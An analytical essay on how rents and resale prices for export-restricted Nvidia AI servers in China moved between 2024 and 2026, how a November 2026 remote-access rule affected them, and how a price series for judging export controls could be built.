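Restricted chips were once cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. In September 2024 four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while comparable American companies charged about $10. Lower running costs may explain part of the discount. Another likely cause is that data-centre owners had bought too many chips. The *Financial Times* took the low rents as a sign of abundant smuggled supply. Smuggling can bring Chinese rents down to the foreign level, but it can't easily push them 40 per cent lower, because nobody would go on smuggling chips into a market where they earn less.

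Later reports of empty data centres support this. TechSpot reported that by March 2025 the monthly rent of a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, and that some operators preferred to leave their machines idle. A single H100 had sold for up to 200,000 yuan at the height of the boom (MIT Technology Review (2025)). Low rents in this period are therefore poor evidence that the restrictions were failing, although the idle machines had plainly reached China.

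The discount also depended on the supplier. Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies, which customers used if they insisted on a reliable supplier without smuggled chips, charged two to four times as much as the small ones. After discounts, their prices were roughly the same as Amazon's $15 to $32 an hour.

By June 2026 rents in China had caught up with or passed American ones, according to a *Financial Times* survey reported by Tom's Hardware. But Chinese rents have risen far less than resale prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), part of the price-reporting company's regular survey, gives an average of 39,000 yuan a month for a server with eight A100s. That is about $8 an hour, a third more than in 2024. One H100 server was on offer at 87,000 yuan a month, only 16 per cent above the depressed level of March 2025. Abroad, some long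 leases on Nvidia chips of the H100's generation had been renewed at up to twice the original price, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

Remote access could explain why restricted chips carry a larger premium in China when resold than when rented. A Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia won't pay much more to rent them in Shanghai, so foreign rents limit Chinese ones. They don't limit resale prices in the same way if the buyer needs to own the machine or keep its data in China. The rental gap can therefore be small even when chips are severely scarce inside the country.

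Rents can also help check resale prices. In April 2026 a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, so an owner who had paid 7 million yuan needed about three years to recover the price, not counting electricity. At November's price of 20 million yuan, an owner would need about 417,000 yuan a month, or $11 per chip-hour, to recover the price in four years, when the rent outside China was a little over $7 per chip-hour. Few cloud companies can afford to buy at that price unless Chinese rents rise well above the foreign level.

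### After the rule of November 2026

Restricting remote access should raise prices in China and lower them elsewhere, because it sends some Chinese customers back to the black market and leaves foreign data centres with spare capacity. Prices moved in those directions. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) cites *Washington Post* reporting that sellers in Shenzhen wanted up to $3.4 million for a B300 server. Outside China, one index of B300 rents fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 after the rule, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Owners were trying to sell thousands of B300s they had apparently meant for data centres with Chinese tenants (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*).

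The rule's contribution is much less certain. According to The Insider's *WP*, one Shenzhen trader said a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier, which would mean a rise of at least 50 per cent. But the *Financial Times* figure for October was already 18.5 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, which would mean a rise of only 8 to 23 per cent. SMM found sellers asking about 17 million yuan in late September for unnamed top-end servers. If those were B300s, the price had doubled between June and September, well before BIS published anything. Traders may have anticipated the rule, since dealers who expect a shortage have reason to store chips and sell them later.

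Rents outside China could have fallen for other reasons. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10 per cent in November. Elon Musk replied that only smaller clusters were getting cheaper and that large, fast ones were still getting more expensive each month (金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026)). Short-term rents for the B200 were still 28 per cent higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Chips released by the rule are a plausible cause of the November dip, but they did not reverse a much longer rise.

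### How far to trust the quotations

Nearly all the resale prices are asking prices from a few anonymous traders. A dealer loses nothing by quoting a journalist a high price, and predicting further rises may push real customers to buy sooner. The Shenzhen trader said demand is very low above a certain price, so some servers may rarely sell at $3 million. The customers are also not all Chinese, since another seller had been supplying Russians and Iranians for years.

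The number of sales behind each price is unknown and could be five or five hundred. Specifications also differ. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that the *Financial Times* compared the mid-2026 Chinese price of a B300 system with an American price of about $400,000. Reuters had used an American price of $550,000 in April. The Chinese premium in June is 175 per cent using the lower American price and 100 per cent using the higher one. Memory, networking equipment or a support contract could account for the difference between the two American prices.

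Smuggled goods are also worth less than the same goods with a warranty. Vendors in 2023 offered no support, and some passed off refurbished chips as A100s. By July 2025 about a dozen small companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). On this count, the reported price gaps understate the extra cost of a working chip. If one chip in 20 is fake or soon fails beyond repair, a gap of 50 per cent becomes 58 per cent.

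The broad pattern still holds. Even if buyers paid only half of what Shenzhen dealers asked in November 2026, a B300 server would have cost at least two and a half times the American price. But the evidence is too rough to measure the effect of a single rule.

### What a useful price series would record

SMM's rental survey is the closest to a regular series, with 19 indices by chip, region and contract. Its notes show how much prices depend on the terms. The H100 server at 87,000 yuan a month came with a one-year lease, while leases of four to five years in the same region had cost 75,000 to 76,000 yuan in August. For top-end servers, sellers wanted 14.1 million yuan for later delivery and up to 18 million for immediate delivery. A researcher who compared later-delivery prices before a rule with immediate-delivery prices after it could find an increase of up to 28 per cent that was unrelated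 to the rule.

A price series for judging export controls would need completed sales rather than offers. For each sale, it would record the number of units, the exact model, memory and network equipment, the delivery date, the length of any lease and the warranty. It should also separate chips with import papers from those without. SMM's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts* reports that one large Chinese cloud company now demands a customs declaration and proof of ownership before it rents a server, so smuggled servers can no longer compete with legal ones for every customer.

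A useful price series would pair each Chinese price with a foreign price for the same specification, contract terms and date. It should also track an unrestricted server sold in both markets. If that server costs 12 per cent more in Shenzhen than in Singapore, 12 percentage points of the B300's premium in Shenzhen probably reflect ordinary tax and transport costs. Weekly prices from several months before an export rule would show whether the gap was already widening.
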